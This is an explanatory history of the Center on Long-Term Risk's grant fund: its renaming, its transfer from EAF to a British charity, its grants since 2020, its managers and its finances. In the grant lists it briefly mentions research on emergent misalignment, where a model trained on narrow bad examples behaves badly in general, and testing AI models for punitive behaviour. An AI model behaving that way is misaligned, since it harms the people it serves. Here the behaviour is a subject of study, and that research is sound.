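They deliberately left "suffering" out of the name and put it in the tagline and mission statement instead. In their experience, academics and other people outside effective altruism tend to associate the word with direct charity or activism on present-day problems. EAF had rejected the name "S-risk Fund" in 2018 partly with poker players in mind, and now it was thinking of researchers. This fits EAF's recent contact with researchers. In May 2019 it had held a workshop near San Francisco for 21 specialists in AI safety and strategy, including people from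 DeepMind and OpenAI.

The staff thought that "risk" would still convey a focus on preventing bad outcomes "to some degree". But an organisation that worked only on preventing human extinction could use the same name, so a stranger cannot tell from the name what distinguishes CLR from most other longtermist groups.

Most replies to the Center on Long-Term Risk's announcement were friendly and concerned smaller matters. One reader had wondered why the name used "on" and not "for", then realised that a "Center for Long-Term Risk" might seem to be in favour of risk. Another asked whether to pronounce CLR as "clear". The staff had surveyed people about that pronunciation, found that few liked it, and settled on saying the three letters.

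### When the fund changed its name

The fund's renaming is harder to date, but it probably happened between 6 March and 8 December 2020. EAF still called it the EAF Fund on 23 December 2019, and CLR referred only to "our fund" in the March announcement. It was the CLR Fund by 8 December 2020, when Torges posted the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* on the EA Forum.

No known announcement would narrow this down. The EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* page lists posts about the launch, the first application round and the renaming of FRI, but none about a new name for the fund. CLR's grant list doesn't help either, because it now presents all the grants, back to 2018, under the current name.

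Only the fund's name seems to have changed. Gloor, Tomasik and Vollmer, who had managed the fund since its launch, still decided its grants in August 2020, although Vollmer had left CLR's staff in June.

### From project to independent charity

CLR was not yet a separate organisation in 2020. To save effort, EAF kept its old name for its legal entities, and in its own version of the announcement, the Effective Altruism Foundation's *EAF/FRI are now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* (2020), it described CLR as the project that would carry out most of its activities. A donor who gave to CLR or its fund that year was, legally, giving to EAF or one of its sister charities. The separation took several more years:

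- **6 March 2020:** FRI becomes CLR, still a project of EAF.
- **25 March 2021:** The constitution of a new British charity, also called the Center on Long-Term Risk, bears this date.
- **7 July 2021:** The charity joins the register for England and Wales.
- **2021–22:** EAF transfers CLR's operations to the new charity, most of them by the end of 2021.
- **16 December 2024:** EAF's Swiss foundation is in formal liquidation.
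- **2025:** EAF ceases operations.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* for 2024 gives the dates of the charity's founding, and CLR's *Transparency* page gives the year EAF ceased operations. Even well-informed people could lose track of these changes. The EA Forum's entry on CLR was last edited in May 2023, almost two years after the charity was registered, and still describes CLR as part of EAF.

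That mistake is understandable, because the two organisations stayed close. EAF and its sister charities in Germany and the United States kept collecting donations for CLR, and CLR advised them on grants but never gave them money. They also shared people. Vollmer, formerly EAF's co-director, became a trustee of the new charity on the day it was registered. Amrit Sidhu-Brar, who was on CLR's senior management team from March 2023 to June 2024, sat on EAF's board when the liquidation began.

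EAF chose to close, but CLR's trustees did not explain the decision in their report. One plausible reason is that EAF had little left to do. By 2022 its largest programme was supporting CLR, which now had its own charity. In 2024 EAF passed donations on to CLR, including some restricted to particular purposes. EAF's liquidator is Daniel Kestenholz, who had worked part-time on its operations until 2020.

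## The CLR Fund's grants and money since mid-2020

From June 2020 to late November 2026, the fund made 37 grants worth about $1.3 million. Nearly two-thirds of the money went to the eleven grants that began in 2020 and 2021. Later grants were smaller, and the three since January 2025 total less than $8,000. The table below uses the Center on Long-Term Risk's grant list. It counts each grant, including any renewals, in the year of its first payment, and the totals use the exchange rates of the time.

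| Year | New grants | Approximate total | Largest grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, from June | 4 | $300,000 | Johannes Treutlein, $144,579 |
| 2021 | 7 | $530,000 | University of Michigan, $251,060 |
| 2022 | 8 | $190,000 | Timothy Chan, $85,144 |
| 2023 | 5 | $100,000 | Eleos Citrini, $38,511 |
| 2024 | 10 | $170,000 | Sylvester Kollin, £39,180 |
| 2025 | 1 | $1,300 | Anders Cairns Woodruff, $1,300 |
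| 2026, to November | 2 | $6,600 | Matt Hampton, $5,000 |

Only two of the 37 grants supported organisations, the University of Michigan and the charity Animal Ethics. The others supported individuals, and the median grant was about $12,000.

### The University of Michigan grant

During 2020, CLR looked briefly into three areas where it might make grants: moral circle expansion, the influence of malevolent people, and technical research on bargaining between machine-learning systems. By December it was actively seeking grantees only in the third, according to its plans for 2021. This search probably led to the largest grant in the fund's history, $251,060 paid to the University of Michigan in October 2021 for two years of work on bargaining agents under Michael Wellman, a professor of computer science.

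Wellman's method, empirical game-theoretic analysis, is meant for games too complicated to solve on paper. Researchers write or train several strategies, have a computer play them against each other many times, and record the average payoffs. They then solve the much smaller game that these averages define. If they find a new strategy that does better against the solution, they add it and repeat.

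Suppose two agents have to divide 10 units, and the simulations compare a tough strategy with a soft one. A tough agent gets 6 against a soft agent, which gets 4. Two soft agents get 5 each, and two tough agents fail to agree and get nothing. If each agent is tough with probability q, its opponent expects 6(1 − q) from being tough and 4q + 5(1 − q) from being soft. These are equal when q is 1/5, so neither agent can then gain by changing its own behaviour. But in one case out of 25 both agents are tough and the bargaining fails. CLR wanted to prevent such failures between powerful AI systems.

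The grant paid for some of Wellman's time, part of a senior research scientist's time, a graduate student, travel and computing. The managers hoped Wellman's publications would lead researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning to give bargaining more attention. In this field, several AI systems learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The managers also hoped other researchers would use the project's training environments and ready-made algorithms.

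The managers disagreed about the ultimate merit of this research but concluded that it was "a bet worth taking". They did not publish the arguments on each side. Their published explanation mostly concerns Wellman, an accomplished academic in the right fields with links to several AI safety organisations. This is good evidence that he would do the work well, but not that better tools for studying bargaining would eventually reduce s-risks. The grant makes up almost a fifth of the money the fund has given since June 2020.

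### Investments in researchers

Johannes Treutlein, a former staff member, received $144,579 in three payments for a master's degree in computer science at the University of Toronto. The original two-year grant covered tuition and living expenses. The fund added money when the pandemic delayed his start, and again when he extended his studies. He planned to work on multi-agent reinforcement learning, a topic proposed in CLR's research agenda, but did not intend to make s-risks the main focus of his career. The managers hoped he would still contribute occasionally.

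Caspar Oesterheld, then a doctoral student at Duke University, received $100,000 in two equal parts to free up time for research and visit collaborators more often. In 2020 he and Vincent Conitzer had written a paper on safe Pareto improvements. A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain so that every party ends up at least as well off as it would have been otherwise, however the bargaining would have gone. Surrogate goals are one way to attempt such an improvement. The fund later supported two more projects on safe Pareto improvements, by Nathaniel Sauerberg in 2023 and Sung En Chiang in 2024. CLR now calls safe Pareto improvements its main line of work on conflict between AI systems.

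Nisan Stiennon received $81,000 to spend a year studying what it means for two agents to cooperate, instead of working in industry. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect against an equally cooperative program with different code. Stiennon wanted to define "trying to cooperate" precisely enough to prove theorems about it, so that designers could build agents that reliably cooperate with any other agent that is also trying to cooperate. The managers thought the question was central to CLR's agenda but were unsure about his exact methods. They relied on his CV, one reference and a conversation between him and a CLR staff member.

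The fund also supported Anthony DiGiovanni, a doctoral student in statistics at the University of Michigan. The first of his three payments, $36,081, covered a semester's tuition and a monthly stipend so that he did not have to work as a teaching assistant. He estimated that this freed about 15 hours a week for 15 weeks, which works out at $160 per hour. The managers made the grant partly because they thought the teaching job would be much worse for his career and expected him to make important contributions soon. DiGiovanni later joined CLR, wrote its introduction to s-risks, and co-wrote several of its papers on safe Pareto improvements.

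Samuel Martin's grants also led to published work. He received £60,000 in three payments in 2021 and 2022, and another £26,000 in January 2023, to connect research on multi-agent AI safety with specific ways things could go catastrophically wrong. In 2022 he, Clifton and DiGiovanni published an analysis of when technical work to reduce conflict between AI systems makes a difference.

The $47,409 grant to Animal Ethics in August 2020 fits this pattern less well. It paid for efforts to get academics and animal advocates to take wild-animal suffering more seriously. When the managers funded the Wild Animal Initiative in 2019, they said they might make no further grants in this area. They now thought that learning to see an inconvenient problem as a problem might change people's moral outlook for a long time. But they worried about activists who might, for example, call for the destruction of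 rainforests, and they wanted to find out whether such work was robustly valuable before considering another grant to Animal Ethics. The list contains no second grant to the charity, but in 2022 the fund gave £8,000 to Gary O'Brien for research on long-term wild-animal suffering and $7,000 to Asher Soryl for work on subjects including the ethics of panspermia, the spreading of life to other planets.

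### Tuition, living costs and short projects

From 2022 the fund made few large research grants. The main exceptions were Martin's last grant and £43,000 to Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea for a year of research on the possibility that advanced AI will arrive soon. In June 2022 the fund paid three people between £9,060 and £9,600 each for projects lasting two or three months. One studied what moral uncertainty implies for prioritizing s-risks, another studied why neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, and the third summarized a mathematical theory of how agents should reason when they cannot describe the world exactly.

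Much of the rest went to university study. In 2024 five students received more than four-fifths of the money, to study subjects including philosophy of science, multi-agent safety, and the moral psychology of animals and digital minds. The fund had paid for degrees before, while also funding Wellman's and Stiennon's research.

Several people received repeated support. Timothy Chan got $6,393 in 2021 to spend four months in Beijing among people working on global priorities, $85,144 in 2022 for a master's degree in computer science, and £9,000 in 2024 for a joint project testing AI models for punitive behaviour. The managers said they funded the Beijing trip because he seemed seriously committed to reducing s-risks and might contribute later. His master's grant is the largest that CLR lists without giving reasons. CLR explains every grant up to December 2021 in its list, usually in a paragraph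 or more, but only briefly describes each of the 26 since then, so outsiders can no longer see the managers' doubts or their reasons for making a grant.

The three most recent grants are all for research:

- **Anders Cairns Woodruff** received $1,300 in October 2025 to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow examples of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general.
- **Matt Hampton** received $5,000 in February 2026 to model the conditions that specific harmful scenarios would require.
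- **Tim Parker** received £1,200 in March 2026 for work on acausal interactions between advanced AI agents.

### From open rounds to rolling applications

In December 2020 CLR wrote that general application rounds had not been very valuable. It planned to investigate particular fields and then approach people in them, but realised it would first have to do more research of its own. It wanted to produce examples of the kind of work on bargaining it would fund, and it needed to understand malevolence better as a research area before deciding what to support there.

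The Michigan grant fits that plan, but most later ones do not. For 2022, CLR expected to use the fund mostly to support individuals in its own community. The managers now consider applications as they arrive, with no deadlines. This suits a student who needs an answer before term starts, or a researcher with a two-month project. The managers therefore judge each applicant against a standard of their own rather than against a batch of other applicants.

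The fund has served partly as a way into CLR. In 2024 it paid Niels Warncke £3,200 and Dylan Xu $3,000 to work with CLR's staff before joining its summer fellowship. Warncke now leads CLR's empirical research, according to CLR's review of 2025. These small grants let CLR see how people worked before taking them on. They come close to the limits of the rule against paying for CLR's own work, because CLR's staff collaborated on the projects, but the money went to people CLR did not yet employ.

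### The managers

All three original managers left in 2021. Emery Cooper, a researcher at CLR, replaced Gloor. Torges, who ran CLR's operations, replaced Vollmer, and Tobias Baumann, who had proposed surrogate goals, replaced Tomasik. Linh Chi Nguyen joined as a fourth manager and last appears on the November 2022 grants. CLR lists Baumann, Cooper and Torges for every grant from January 2023 to March 2026.

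Granted AI, a grant-search site that reproduces an earlier version of the fund's page, lists Tristan Cook, CLR's managing director since 2025, as the third manager instead of Torges. The copied text predates the October 2025 grant, so the two versions conflict. In a report they approved that month, CLR's trustees said the managers included two board members. Baumann and Torges sit on the board and Cook does not, which slightly favours the grant list, though the trustees may have repeated the previous year's wording.

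The fund remains close to its parent organization, whose board appoints the managers, as it did in 2018. Cooper has since moved to a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that works on cooperation between AI systems, so she has weaker ties to CLR than most of the managers have had.

### Which charity paid

EAF paid all the grants up to the end of 2022. After CLR became an independent charity in 2021, its managers recommended grants and EAF sent the money. CLR made its first payment in May 2023, giving Sylvester Kollin £3,000 for research on decision theory. According to the grant list, CLR paid two of the five grants in 2023, nine of the ten in 2024, and all three since then. EAF paid its last grant, to Warncke, in May 2024, seven months before its liquidation was under way.

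The trustees' reports and the list of grants give different counts. For 2023, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) reported three grants of its own, totalling £31,533, and four by EAF, totalling £63,900. The list has only three EAF grants, but they add up to almost exactly £63,900. The two CLR grants on the list add up to only about £15,500, which leaves about £16,000 unexplained.

For 2024, the Center on Long-Term Risk again reported three grants of its own, now totalling £128,874, and four by EAF, totalling £9,724. "Three" is probably a mistake, because CLR's three largest grants that year total only about £87,000. The trustees may have carried the number over from the year before. "Four" could be correct, because the four smallest grants of 2024 total about £9,600, close to the amount reported for EAF, although three of them are listed as paid by CLR.

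The combined totals for 2024 are much closer, at £138,598 in the report and about £134,000 on the list, so the uncertainty is mainly about which charity paid, not how much the fund gave away. A note to the same accounts gives a third figure, £137,486 for grants from the fund by CLR alone, and does not explain why it differs from the £128,874.

### What the fund held

On 30 November 2020 the fund held $576,879. It had held about $600,000 in mid-December 2019 and had since paid out roughly $285,000, so about $260,000 must have come in during the year. Some of this may have been investment gains, because CLR invests money it is unlikely to need soon in the global stock market. CLR could not use the fund's money for its own operations, even though its reserves had shrunk and it was trying to raise $550,000.

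After that date the fund paid out about another $1.07 million, nearly twice what it had held. It must therefore have received at least $500,000 more, but the accounts do not show how much came from new donors. They record only the money that CLR itself held for the fund:

| | July 2021 to December 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | £118,787 | £40,790 | £136,949 |
| Granted | £0 | £31,533 | £137,486 |
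| Held at the end | £118,787 | £128,044 | £127,507 |

These balances are not directly comparable with the $576,879 from 2020, because EAF was also holding money for the fund. In the first period, the Center on Long-Term Risk made no grants itself but recommended nine to EAF, worth $304,350. That count probably leaves out grants from before CLR's operations moved to the new charity, because the list contains 14 new grants for the same months, including the one to Michigan. The stable balance from 2022 to 2024 is therefore weak evidence of whether the fund as a whole was growing or shrinking.

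The receipts are also hard to interpret. The accounts classify all of them as grants, not individual donations. In 2024 EAF was closing and transferring restricted donations to CLR, so some of the £136,949 received that year may be money that donors had given to the fund long before.

More recent figures are scarce. In April 2026 the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, still listed the 2024 accounts as CLR's latest, and CLR has usually filed at the end of October. In 2026 Granted AI listed the fund's balance as about $387,000 and its grants to date as over $1.8 million. The grants on CLR's list total only about $1.6 million, so the balance figure may also be wrong.

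Upheaval at CLR is a more likely cause of the few grants since January 2025 than lack of money. CLR held £127,507 just before then, about 20 times what the fund has given since. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, his successor as head of research left in August, and CLR cut back its work with the wider s-risk community, from which the fund draws many of its grantees. The number of applications may also have fallen, but CLR has not published it.

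### The Center for Emerging Risk Research

By December 2020, some of CLR's staff were also advising the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), a new Swiss nonprofit with far more money. CERR later became Polaris Ventures and, in 2025, Macroscopic Ventures. CLR said its fund would operate independently of CERR, but the two shared people. According to The Org's directory entry *Stefan Torges*, Torges helped run Polaris from May 2021 to June 2023 while he was CLR's director of operations. He was also one of the fund's managers for most of that time. Forethought's staff profile *Stefan Torges* credits him with overseeing more than $20 million in AI safety grants at Macroscopic. That is over 12 times what the CLR Fund has granted since 2018.

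At the end of 2021 CLR was satisfied with the size and rigour of its recommendations for CERR. But it had failed to make progress on systematic studies of whole fields, and had usually looked into opportunities it learned of through its existing network. CLR had hoped to change the same habit in its own fund a year earlier.

CLR advised CERR, which was also one of its funders and gave it about $1.24 million in 2021. CLR said it might have serious difficulty maintaining its operations without this support. By October 2023, CLR's trustees were describing the advice as a past activity, though the funding continued. Macroscopic still works on a much larger scale than the fund. In autumn 2026, it collaborated on a call for proposals about how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* put the call's budget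 at around $10 million, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million.

### The fund in late 2026

The fund is still open. In December 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Work with us* page invited applications from individuals and organisations at any time. The managers are most interested in people who want to do research in CLR's priority areas, but will consider anyone they think can do good work on s-risks. Donors can give to the fund by contacting CLR.

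In June 2026 CLR also launched a programme that employs independent researchers on renewable one-year contracts and lets them choose their own research. Four people had joined by November, according to CLR's *Research Affiliates Program* page. One of them, Matthew Hampton, is probably the person who received $5,000 from the fund in February. Established researchers are likely to prefer a salary and a research manager to a small grant. The fund remains useful to students, people with short projects, and anyone who does not want to work for CLR. It has also outlasted the larger Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in 2026.
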